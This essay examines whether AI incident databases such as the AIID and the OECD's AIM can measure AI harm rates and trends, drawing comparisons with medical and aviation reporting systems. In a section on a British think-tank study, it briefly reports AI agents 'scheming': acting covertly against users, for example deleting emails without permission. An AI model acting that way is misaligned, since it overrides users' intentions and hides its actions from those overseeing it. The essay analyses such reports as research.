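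AI incident reports have one clear advantage over search data because each record describes an identifiable event. Nobody outside Google could find out whether a person who typed "flu symptoms" had the flu, and people could make a million such searches in a winter when nobody was ill. An AIID incident usually comes with a date, a place, named parties and links to its sources, so a researcher can check it, merge it with duplicates or reject it. The number of incidents that remain is a minimum for the number of harms that occurred.

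### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path from a harm to a database as a funnel with six filters. Somebody must notice the harm (detection) and recognize it as a failure of AI (attribution). A record must be made and kept (recording), and it must reach someone who reports it (disclosure). The database must then collect the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

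The pass rates in the table below are invented to show how the filters combine. Each percentage applies only to harms that got through the filters above it, so multiplying the percentages gives the probability that a harm is reported.

| Filter | Robotaxi injures a pedestrian | Voice-cloning scam | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| Attribution | 95% | 40% | 20% |
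| Recording | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Capture | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Scope | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| **Records per 100,000 harms** | **about 59,000** | **about 290** | **about 8** |

If a database with these pass rates held equal numbers of scams and robotaxi injuries, about 200 scams would have occurred for every injury. Small changes in the pass rates also multiply. A harm with a 50% chance of passing each filter has a 1.6% chance of being recorded. If each chance rises to 60%, the overall chance rises to 4.7%, and the count triples even if the harm is no more common.

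Nobody has measured the real pass rates, but there is some evidence about how the filters work. Detection fails most often for harms that are visible only when many people's experiences are compared. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube, whose recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. A viewer who saw such a video could not tell that other people were seeing fewer.

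Incidents involving fakes and scams are particularly hard to attribute to a developer. Booth found that more than a third of the AIID's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton said this happens because when a scam circulates on Facebook, journalists name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that produced the fake. Comparing developers by incident count would therefore leave out the incidents with unknown developers, and this would probably most benefit the makers of the tools that scammers prefer.

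Even when people know that an AI system caused the harm, the evidence may not exist or may stay private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing or making purchases. It notes that incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's browser history or its chain of thought, the text in which it works out what to do. Paeth and colleagues add that a system's logs may never have captured the failure, or somebody may have destroyed them. Compulsory reporting would not recover evidence that was never recorded or has been destroyed.

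Companies disclose few incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three incident databases and compared the incidents with the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator. The companies that supplied or used the AI systems had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Their filings warned of the type of risk involved for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or to the supply of reliable news.

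These figures understate the secrecy because the researchers counted quite general warnings about AI as disclosure of a risk, and could only study incidents that had already reached a database. New laws may not make the records more complete. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities do not have to publish the reports.

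Capture depends on what the AIID's few regular contributors read, and for AIM it depends on which outlets its news service follows. Scope is the easiest filter to change, because an editor only has to rewrite a definition.

A harm that is likely to pass one filter is often likely to pass the others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic and novel harms that obviously involve AI and happen to vocal, well-resourced people in English-speaking countries. They are moderately likely to include cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court, and least likely to include slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote populations. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

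Differences in reporting rates make it hard to correct the counts with a single multiplier. Multiplying every AIID total by 100 would still leave the count for credit scoring far too low relative to the count for robotaxis. An analyst would need a separate reporting probability for each kind of harm, and probably for each country and year.

### Official warnings about voluntary reports

Agencies in medicine and aviation have collected voluntary reports of suspected harm for decades, a practice known as spontaneous reporting. They have much more experience with such data than anyone has with AI incidents, and they tell users not to calculate rates from the reports.

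The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of side effects from medicines in a database called AEMS. It states that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence" of the events they describe. Many reports are duplicates or incomplete, and a patient's illness or another drug may have caused the event. In its guidance on FAERS, the database that AEMS replaced in March 2026, the FDA added that reporting varies with publicity and with how long a product has been on the market.

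Visitors to the new system's public dashboard must first accept a further warning. The warning, quoted in Fiscus (2026), *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, rules out using the data alone to establish rates, evaluate changes in rates over time, or compare rates between products. People most often want these same three things from AI incident counts. For medical devices, FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* gives two reasons that apply equally to AI: people may not report events, and the agency doesn't know how often each device is used.

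The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and FDA run, accepts reports of any health problem after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that media attention can increase the number of reports, because people who hear about side effects may report any illness that follows a vaccination. It also says that calculating how often an event occurs is "usually not possible", because the number of people vaccinated is usually unavailable. COVID-19 was an exception, because the CDC received reliable counts of doses.

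With dose counts, researchers can calculate reports per million doses. To estimate a harm rate from that figure, they also need to know what share of harms people reported and what share of reports describe harm the vaccine caused.

VAERS also shows how a measuring instrument can change over time. Until May 2025, its public files contained only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. The CDC and the FDA then added all the follow-up reports. Someone who compared downloads from before and after the change would see many more reports of the same events.

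In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report dangerous situations in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration gives those who file within ten days limited immunity from penalties. Even with this incentive, NASA's *ASRS Database Report Set Altitude Deviations* (2008) explains that the ASRS receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude, which might represent over half of all such events or only a small fraction. It adds that near-collisions may look more common in one area than another only because pilots there support the programme more.

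The totals also depend on the amount of flying. NASA counted 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic cut air traffic. This 39% drop is very weak evidence about whether an individual flight became safer. The FAA advises against using the reports to determine trends or how problems are distributed, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

These systems have advantages that AI incident databases lack. The law requires vaccine manufacturers and healthcare providers to report certain events, and most ASRS reports come from people who were present at the incident. If the agencies that run these systems still won't calculate rates from the reports, it seems rash to calculate AI harm rates from news stories submitted by volunteers.

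But the warnings don't prove that a rate is unobtainable. Several of them concern only what reports can establish on their own, so an analyst might still be able to estimate a rate by combining reports with other data, as advocates of statistical correction propose. The agencies may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to statistics. Fiscus, for example, expects the new dashboard to lead to more claims of vaccine injury, whether or not there is evidence that a vaccine was responsible.

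### How many drug reactions go unreported

Researchers have measured the probability that a drug reaction gets reported, but nobody has done this for AI harm in general. They look for reactions by a more thorough method, such as monitoring patients in a hospital or general practice, and then check how many were reported to the authorities.

The best-known review of unreported drug reactions is by Hazell and Shakir (2006). As *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes it, they collected 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

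The spread is a bigger obstacle to calculating a rate than the high median. If 94% of reactions go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the reported one. At 82% it is between five and six times, and at 98% it is 50 times. If an analyst knew only that a drug's under-reporting fell in the middle half of these estimates, the highest possible rate would be nine times the lowest, and half of the estimates were outside that range.

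Even the gravest drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach from the body. Of 674 cases over six years, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. To recover the true number of cases, one would have to multiply the reports by 25 in the Canadian study and by 1.4 at the Australian centre, although the conditions were of broadly similar severity. The difference may lie more in the hospitals and reporting systems than in the reactions.

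The reporting probability also changes over time. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, note that reports in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018. Most of the increase probably came from more people reporting, since it is hard to believe that medicines there became nearly ten times as harmful in six years.

Dividing reports by exposure doesn't always show whether the rate of harm has changed. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, reports of serious drug reactions to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than the number of outpatient prescriptions. Reports per prescription therefore rose considerably. But doctors may have been prescribing more dangerous drugs, or doctors and manufacturers may have become more willing to report, and the two counts aren't enough to distinguish between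 these explanations.

This evidence could count against the sceptics, because it shows that under-reporting can be measured. Researchers who know that 4% of cases reach the authorities can correct for it. But each of these measurements required a more complete count of the same reaction in the same place, and that count already measures the harm there without the voluntary reports. Applying the resulting multiplier elsewhere is risky because reporting rates vary widely. For AI, the multiplier would have to come from a different kind of harm.

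### What a lower bound can justify

The sceptics' argument leaves room for a minimum. The reporting probability can't exceed 100%, so if every record is a separate and genuine harm, the true number of harms is at least the number of records. Dividing by the exposure gives a minimum rate:

**harm rate ≥ verified count ÷ exposure**

With 20 verified cases among 200 million users, the harm rate is at least 0.1 per million users. If the company has published only an upper limit on its users, say 400 million, the rate is at least 0.05 per million. Underestimating the number of users would make the minimum too high.

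NASA makes the same point about ASRS with a hypothetical figure, arguing that if it received 881 reports of aircraft straying off their tracks in a year, at least 881 such events must have happened. This is true only if no two people reported the same event. NASA's 2008 set includes a descent into Atlanta that both a crew member and the air traffic controller reported. NASA had combined their reports into one record, and duplicates must be combined this way before a count can serve as a lower bound on events.

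The records must also describe real harms caused by the product. Vaxopedia (2016) cites a study in which only 3% of the events reported to VAERS were definitely due to the vaccine, so a raw VAERS total is not a minimum for vaccine injuries. The AIID is better suited to setting a minimum because its editors require that the AI system played a causal role. But they record allegations without ruling on them, so a cautious analyst would count only independently confirmed cases.

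Mengesha and colleagues' search for self-harm cases shows how much cleaning the data can change a count. They used a language model to estimate the number of harms in each of the 12 matching AIID entries for 2025, and the estimates totaled between 10,014 and 110,025. When they read the entries, they found that only six were about individual people. Three described safety tests in which researchers had got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three were general accounts of the problem. Two of the general accounts contributed almost all of the total. Six could therefore serve as a minimum count for 2025, if the allegations are true.

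Mengesha and colleagues argue that because so many AI harms go unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is plausible, but it relies on a judgement about how many harms are missing, while a cleaned count gives a minimum whatever the reporting probability. The argument is least reliable where the press covers a few cases intensively, because a handful of deaths can then produce dozens of entries.

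Allmendinger and colleagues have produced the most thoroughly cleaned count so far. They removed AIM entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, merged duplicates across the three databases, and counted later lawsuits as part of the original event. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Language models did most of the sorting and humans checked a sample, so some errors must remain. Still, it seems safe to say that AI has been involved in several thousand harmful events.

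The true figure could be far higher. In January 2026, Booth cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour after an update let users digitally undress real women and minors in photographs. At that rate it would have produced about 160,000 images a day, yet the databases might record the whole episode as a single incident. For harms on this scale, or harms too private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and company data instead.

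Minimum counts also can't rank products or show trends. If one chatbot has harmed at least 20 people and another at least five, the second may still have harmed more.

A minimum can still be enough to justify action. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and prevents half of a certain kind of fraud, and verified cases alone cause $5 million in losses a year. The safeguard would save at least $2.5 million in its first year, and preventing unreported fraud would add to the savings. But if the verified losses were only $100,000, they wouldn't justify rejecting the safeguard, because the real losses might be 50 times as high.

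Some decisions don't depend on numbers, because the reports describe how things go wrong. About 20 of the 50 records in NASA's 2008 set concern departures from one airport, Teterboro in New Jersey. Pilots repeatedly climbed too early when they should have stayed at 1,500 feet, some because they had misread their distance from a navigation beacon and at least one because a colleague had set the wrong altitude before take-off. The records show that competent crews kept making the same mistake with the same procedure, which is a good reason to review how it is written. They can't establish that Teterboro was more dangerous than other airports, since its pilots may have been more willing to report.

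Reports of side effects have a similar use. Vaxopedia credits VAERS with quickly revealing that RotaShield, an early rotavirus vaccine, increased the risk of a dangerous bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. FDA training slides describe FAERS as especially good for events that are rare without the drug, and less useful for common ones. A similar distinction probably applies to AI. When a chatbot tells a student to die, as Google's Gemini did in 2024, one report is enough to reveal a fault. But lenders rejected loan applicants long before they used AI, so one report of a rejection reveals very little.

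But AI incident databases contain less information about causes than ASRS does. Pilots and controllers explain in their own words what they did and why, while the AIID relies mainly on journalists, who rarely know how the system worked. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that the AIID has largely failed in its original aim of helping developers avoid each other's technical mistakes. They mention one exception, a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. It identified 24 sources of risk, but it drew on official investigations, which most AI incidents never receive.

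The researchers argue that the database is still useful for studying how institutions react. In their analysis, incidents involving large technology companies often led to few or no formal responses, while deepfakes with no known maker led to the strongest demands for new laws. Because they compared similar incidents that had and had not received a response, they didn't need to know how many such incidents had occurred.

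A list of known failures is therefore useful for finding cheap, specific remedies, but it is a poor basis for choosing between expensive priorities. A government dividing a budget between scams and biased credit scoring needs to know roughly how common each is, and the filters remove far more cases of biased credit scoring from the reports. A lower bound on harm also cannot settle whether to ban a system. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full assessment must subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing something more dangerous.

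Health agencies therefore treat reports as the start of an inquiry. Each quarter, the FDA publishes a list of possible serious risks it has identified from reports. When the CDC and the FDA see an unusual pattern in VAERS, they investigate it in other systems that depend less on voluntary reporting. No such system exists for most AI harms, so someone who finds a worrying pattern in the AIID usually cannot check how common the harm is.

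## The view that report counts can show whether harm is rising

Report counts might show whether AI harm is rising even if they can't show how much harm there is. If a database records one in every hundred harms both this year and last, then twice as many records means twice as many harms. Mengesha and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they prefer trends to absolute figures because trends are "more robust to stable biases". The argument is valid, so its usefulness depends on whether the biases in AI incident counts are stable.

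### How a constant reporting probability cancels out

Dividing a later count by an earlier one gives the growth form of the equation for recorded counts:

**growth in count = growth in exposure × growth in harm rate × growth in reporting probability**

Growth here means the later figure divided by the earlier one, so a doubling is 2 and a fall of 40% is 0.6. If the reporting probability is the same in both periods, whether 1% or 60%, its growth is 1, and the report count grows as fast as the number of harms. An analyst who also knows how fast exposure grew can work out the change in the harm rate.

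Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, 10 in every million cause harm, and 1% of the harms reach a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 10 records. Two years later, the number of conversations has tripled to 300 million, the harm rate has fallen 40% to 6 per million, and the share of harms that reach the database has tripled to 3%. There are now 1,800 harms and 54 records. The number of records has risen 5.4-fold (3 × 0.6 × 3), while the number of harms has risen 1.8-fold.

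An analyst who assumed a constant reporting probability would overstate the growth in harms by a factor of three. Adjusting for use wouldn't correct this error. Dividing the 5.4-fold growth in reports by the threefold growth in conversations gives 1.8, so the analyst would conclude that harm per conversation had risen by 80% when it had fallen by 40%.

The overall reporting probability can also change when the probability for each kind of harm stays the same. If databases always pick up half of all robotaxi injuries and 0.5% of voice-cloning scams, then 100 injuries and 10,000 scams in the first year produce 50 records each. In the second year, injuries double to 200 and scams halve to 5,000. The number of records rises from 100 to 125, but the number of harms falls by almost half, from 10,100 to 5,200. A total that covers every kind of AI harm is therefore a poor guide to the trend even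 when reporting rates are constant, and a count of one kind of harm is safer.

### The AI Index and the OECD's charts

The best-known trend figures appear in the AI Index, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, AIM, peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. The Index concludes that both sources show "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

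That sentence is accurate because it includes the word "reported". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which draws on the same AIID reports, omits the word and states that AI incidents "are on the rise".

Stanford HAI warns that the AIID's coverage is biased towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. A constant bias would cancel out when comparing years, but this one changed in 2026, when the AIID's editor began searching the Balkan press.

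Late additions also affect the trend. Of the 108 incidents the AIID added between November 2025 and January 2026, 12 date from before 2025, including one from 2020. The latest year's count is usually the least complete, so the rise could be steeper once late incidents are added than it was in the first published figures.

AIM's monthly figures have a different weakness, because news about AI harm can itself become an entry. A single entry, OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), combines $893 million of losses in the United States, £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain and a wave of online-gambling fraud in Africa. Another, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), records the publication of a study that counted nearly 700 incidents. As more people study AI harm, AIM will gain entries even if the harm stays the same. The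 January peak also came while Grok's sexualized images were in the news, and AIM tends to split a long-running story into several events.

One measurement in the Index doesn't depend on news coverage. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025 about whether their organizations had experienced AI incidents. In both years, 8% said they had. Among those organizations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Stanford HAI interprets this as a rise in the number of incidents. But the share giving any other answer also fell, from 28% to 21%, and if those were mostly organizations with more than five incidents, the average number may not have risen.

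The survey doesn't refute the AIID's 55% rise, because it left out China, and companies may not notice their own incidents or may prefer not to mention them. A survey of businesses would also miss most victims of deepfake fraud, who are private individuals. Still, the survey is an independent source that shows no change in how many organizations are affected, which is a reason to be cautious about the steep rises in the databases.

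### How a blog post became a study

On 2 February 2026, Atherton published one of his regular roundups on the AIID's blog, covering those 108 new incidents. Its first section was headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". He described a pattern that recurred from Thailand to Guernsey, in which a fake video of a politician or celebrity promotes an investment and victims transfer money. He called it the largest thread in the batch and part of "an industrial fraud stack". He didn't count the fraud cases, compare them with an earlier period or estimate how many scams took place.

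*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four days later the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The trade site TechCentral.ie followed on 9 February with *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026). In June, McGregor listed the Guardian's use of the analysis among the database's achievements.

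The claim became stronger at each step. Atherton had described a method that many fraudsters share, which a collection of cases can show. "Industrial scale" is a claim about quantity, and "increasingly widespread" is about a trend. Nothing in the roundup supported the trend. The best support for the Guardian's wording was probably a single record in the batch, Incident 1256, in which fraudsters reportedly used deepfake advertisements to defraud 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor.

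The next two roundups included counts. Scams made up 22 of the 109 incidents (20%) added from February to April and 27 of the 148 (18%) added from May to July. Atherton chose where to look, and several of the scams in the earlier batch were Balkan cases from 2023 and 2024, so these figures don't show that deepfake fraud had stopped growing. But anyone who took the February batch as evidence of a trend would have to take these figures as evidence that the trend had levelled off.

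Abraham, McGregor and their colleagues see the episode as a sign of how much the public wants such verdicts, and of the responsibility to get them right. Deepfake fraud may well be growing quickly. A newspaper could test this better by comparing losses reported to banks and police over several years, although those figures also depend on victims coming forward.

### Has the reporting probability stayed constant?

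Fairly small changes in reporting could produce the trends in the databases. A rise from 1% to 1.55% in the share of harms that reach the AIID would account for the whole increase in 2025.

Atherton's submissions account for much of the AIID's growth. By May 2024 he had supplied about 150 of its 657 incidents. By mid-2026, when the database held roughly 1,500, eDiscovery Today found 825 submissions under his name on the AIID leaderboard, with anonymous contributors next at 157. If the two tallies count the same thing, he submitted about four fifths of the incidents added in between. Others might have sent in some of these if he hadn't, but the rate at which the database grows depends on how much time he has. It also depends on money. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) began a series of posts in January 2026 about the database's funding needs. The count would probably rise with a grant for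 a second full-time editor and fall if a grant were lost.

McGregor wrote in June 2026 that after eight years the AIID "still constantly refines" its criteria for accepting incidents.

Automated collection depends on software instead of one editor's time and interests. AIM's count would rise if the OECD switched to a language model that was better at recognizing AI's role in a story, or if its news service added more outlets. Software also affects trends within the AIID's data, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to sort AIID incidents by type of risk and severity. If a newer model sorts them differently, the trend for a category is only meaningful once that model has reclassified the old incidents.

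Companies are also changing what they disclose. In 2026 OpenAI published cases of its own agents misbehaving, some of which outsiders might otherwise never have heard about. Editors can turn each published case into a record, so a company can appear more dangerous just because it discloses more.

Legal pressure can both discourage and increase disclosure of AI harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social-media addiction, a result that could affect about 2,000 similar lawsuits. McGregor thinks that such cases make companies more reluctant to keep records of harm. But lawsuits also reveal deaths and injuries that nobody had publicly connected with AI. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would make it possible to report incidents to the federal government. If it passed, many new reports could arrive even if the underlying harm had not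 changed.

The American health agencies warn that publicity and the age of a product affect reporting in medicine, and there is little reason to expect AI to be different. Changes in reporting habits can have a very large effect. Ghana's reports of drug reactions, for example, rose almost tenfold, which works out at about 46% a year. The AIID's count rose only slightly faster in 2025.

Publicity may affect reports of self-driving car crashes less than reports of deepfakes. In their analysis of self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues treat the bursts of coverage after a fatal crash as short-lived and assume that they don't systematically bias reporting. For deepfakes, they adjust for public interest, which they measure by Google searches for the word. Treating the two differently is a judgement rather than a finding, but it is plausible because crashes leave physical evidence and often a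 police report, while a deepfake is recorded only if somebody takes an interest in it.

The probability that a given kind of harm is reported may rise while the subject is fashionable and fall once it becomes routine. Journalists wrote about the first lawyers who cited court cases that a chatbot had invented, but they are unlikely to cover the thousandth. Google Flu Trends failed because of a similar drift in the relationship between searches and flu cases.

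### Misbehaving agents on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, produced the trend count that took the most care to account for publicity among those published in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work. CLTR's researchers collected 183,420 transcripts of conversations with chatbots and AI agents that people posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They looked for "scheming", in which a system acts against its user's intentions or takes covert or deceptive actions, such as deleting emails without permission. They found 698 incidents, about one for every 260 transcripts, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first.

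The researchers knew that growing interest in the subject might explain the increase, so they also counted posts discussing scheming. Those posts rose by a factor of 1.7, while incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, so incidents grew by a factor of about 2.9 relative to discussion. More discussion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, unless it has a disproportionate effect on what people post.

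After a few transcripts of misbehaving agents go viral, users may look for similar behaviour in their own sessions and post it without discussing scheming in general. The number of posts on a subject also doesn't measure the probability that a user who sees an agent misbehave will share the transcript, which has to stay constant for report counts to show whether harm is rising.

A bigger gap is that the adjustment doesn't account for how much people use agents. If the number of agent sessions run by people who post on X also rose 2.9-fold over those months, that would explain the remaining increase, and agents would have been no more likely to scheme in a given session than before. The count would still be evidence that the total number of such incidents was growing, which matters because more deleted files are a bigger problem whatever the cause.

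Some of the coverage ignored this distinction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* described a growing number of incidents as a growing tendency, and the title of the OECD's AIM entry about the study implied the same. A tendency is a rate per use, and neither the 4.9 nor the 1.7 figure measures use.

CLTR continued to count incidents and recorded 306 in July 2026, up 94% from June, according to *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. That implies about 158 in June. An agent released that summer might have been unusually prone to misbehave. But one would also expect the count to jump like this if a few popular posts had prompted many others, and the monthly totals can't show which explanation is right.

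### Dividing incidents by use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) do try to account for usage, and they reach a much more reassuring conclusion. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per vehicle-mile, because insurers need to know whether the technology is becoming more reliable. They accepted that public data can't give an absolute rate, so they only compared how fast incidents and usage had grown between 2023 and 2025.

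Their incident index averages four series, each measured relative to its own level in 2023:

- AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI.
- Lawsuits about such systems, of which they found 173 filed over the three years.
- Notices, moderation actions and child-safety reports disclosed by OpenAI.
- Account bans and child-safety reports disclosed by Anthropic.

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and, with double weight, business spending on access to models. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of usage had therefore fallen by about 80%.

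The researchers tested whether any one series was responsible by leaving each out in turn. The final ratio then ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. They also left out every possible pair, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception left out the AIID and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own disclosures remained. The incident index then rose 145.8-fold, which they attributed to missing data. OpenAI's European figures start in 2024, and Anthropic made no child-safety reports in 2023, so no growth factor can be calculated from 2023.

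Missing data may also affect the main result. Leaving out ChatGPT's user numbers raises the usage index by 74%, from 19.26 to 33.58. Removing one of five series from a simple average can't raise it by more than 25%, so gaps in some of the series are probably distorting the index.

These tests can show that the result doesn't depend on a single source, but they can't detect a bias common to several sources, such as a general decline in the proportion of failures that become public.

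The result also depends heavily on the denominator. When the team compared AIID incidents with business spending alone, the ratio fell over two years to 8.7% of its starting value, because incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold. They also compared OpenAI's disclosures with ChatGPT messages, the only pair in which both figures come from one company. That ratio fell only to 87.5% of its starting value over one year, from 2024 to 2025, as disclosures grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold.

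Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call their incident index a "very noisy signal" and describe the result as directional. They point out that a falling ratio doesn't measure the size of losses, which they believe is increasing. A typical case in 2022 was an airline chatbot inventing a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. If the rate of incidents falls by 80% while the average loss grows tenfold, an insurer's expected costs per unit of use double.

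### When the direction of a bias is enough

An analyst who can't measure reporting drift may still know which way it went, and sometimes that is all the argument needs. Rearranging the growth equation gives:

**growth in harm rate = (growth in count ÷ growth in exposure) ÷ growth in reporting probability**

| Records per unit of use | Reporting probability | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | Unchanged or rose | Fell at least as much |
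| Rose | Unchanged or fell | Rose at least as much |
| Fell | Fell | Unknown without the size of the drift |
| Rose | Rose | Unknown without the size of the drift |

Trout and colleagues argue that some biases in their data make their conclusion conservative, which would put those biases in the first row. They note that companies' figures include harms that moderation prevented, and that several people may have sent OpenAI notices about the same content. Both inflate the incident index, but inflation affects the trend only if it changes over time. If half of the accounts that Anthropic bans each year have harmed nobody, total bans still grow at the same rate as bans of harmful accounts. The conclusion is conservative only if the share of prevented harms or duplicates went up.

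Their point about detection is better. Companies that invest more in finding violations find more of them, so disclosures would grow even if users behaved no worse. This drift would push the ratio up, which makes a falling ratio more convincing.

For the AIID, however, they suspect the opposite. Public attention increases the number of reports, but incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes ordinary, and they believe this growing under-reporting "heavily" dominates. That puts the AIID series in the third row, where some or all of the apparent improvement could come from failures that nobody wrote about. Leaving this series out raises the incident index from 3.77 to 5.94, more than leaving out any other series does. The overall result mixes biases in both directions, so it can't be called conservative.

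The drop is so large that a decline in reporting is less likely to explain all of it. For the harm rate to have stayed the same, the reporting probability would have had to fall about fivefold in two years, for example from 10% to 2%. If the reporting probability had only halved, the harm rate would still have fallen by 61%. A fivefold fall seems large for a period in which AI was constantly in the news. It is more plausible for failures inside businesses, which have little reason to publicize them. The required fall would also be smaller if the usage index overstates the growth in opportunities for harm. The volume of text that models process grew partly because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which adds to measured usage but not to those opportunities.

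The smaller drop in OpenAI's own figures may be the more trustworthy one. If the company's rules stayed much the same between 2024 and 2025 and it got no worse at detecting violations, then violations per message fell by at least an eighth. The comparison excludes one bulk action from 2024, when OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared chats discoverable, because it made up more than 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative that year. The comparison also assumes that Europe's share of ChatGPT use held steady, since the notices and moderation actions come from reports required by European law while the message counts are worldwide. It covers all violations of OpenAI's rules, including many that hurt nobody.

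## The view that report counts can be statistically corrected

A changing reporting probability matters less if an analyst can estimate how much it has distorted the counts. Epidemiologists routinely do this because they never see every case of a disease, and some researchers want to treat AI incidents the same way. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CDC manual that describes the aim as drawing "sensible conclusions from imperfect data". Some of the proposed methods adjust a count for late reports, amount of use or publicity. Others estimate how many harms no database recorded, search the reports for unusual patterns, or give a range instead of a single number.

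### Late reports, exposure and media attention

Abraham and colleagues applied three corrections in turn to AIID data, including 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025.

They first corrected for late reports, which leave the most recent counts too low. Older incidents show what share usually appears within one month, two months and so on. Dividing a recent count by that share estimates the final count. If 20% of incidents usually appear within a month, four incidents after one month suggest a final total of 20. Among deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day, and 97.7% appeared within four months. The researchers therefore adjusted only the last four months, multiplying the latest count by up to five.

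This correction assumes that delays stay the same, but Atherton's Balkan search added scams from 2023 and 2024, years that a four-month correction would have treated as complete. Recent delays also look shorter than they are, because a dataset that ends in 2025 can't include a 2024 incident that comes to light in 2028. Abraham and colleagues note that incidents from before 2019 often took years to surface. Some of the apparent improvement since then may be due to slow cases that haven't surfaced yet. The correction also magnifies chance variation, since two incidents instead of four would have produced an estimate of 10 instead of 20. It can only recover harms that somebody will eventually report.

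The researchers next divided by exposure. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they needed a proxy, a measurable quantity that should rise and fall with the one they wanted. They chose the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. Because tools go out of date, they halved each star's weight every 24 months. The resulting index measures interest in free software, so it would miss a fraudster who pays for a commercial voice-cloning service.

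From February to September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the series. But the number of stars had grown so much that the adjusted figure was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or whether this was "simply the denominator outpacing the numerator".

The choice of proxy can even reverse a trend. To measure exposure to wrongful arrest through facial recognition, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024. Police searches on one commercial system, however, doubled in about a year. If wrongful arrests had risen by half over the same period, they would have risen by about 40% per jurisdiction using the technology but fallen by 25% per search. For online investment scams, the researchers considered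 dividing by the number of American adults who use the internet. That number has barely changed since 2023, so using it would barely alter the trend in the raw count. The number of scam attempts would be a much better denominator, but nobody records it.

The third correction is for media attention, which can push a count in the wrong direction. In the AIID, self-driving incidents rose after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, because the suspension itself was news. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues fitted this equation to the monthly counts:

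**log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × media + log(exposure)**

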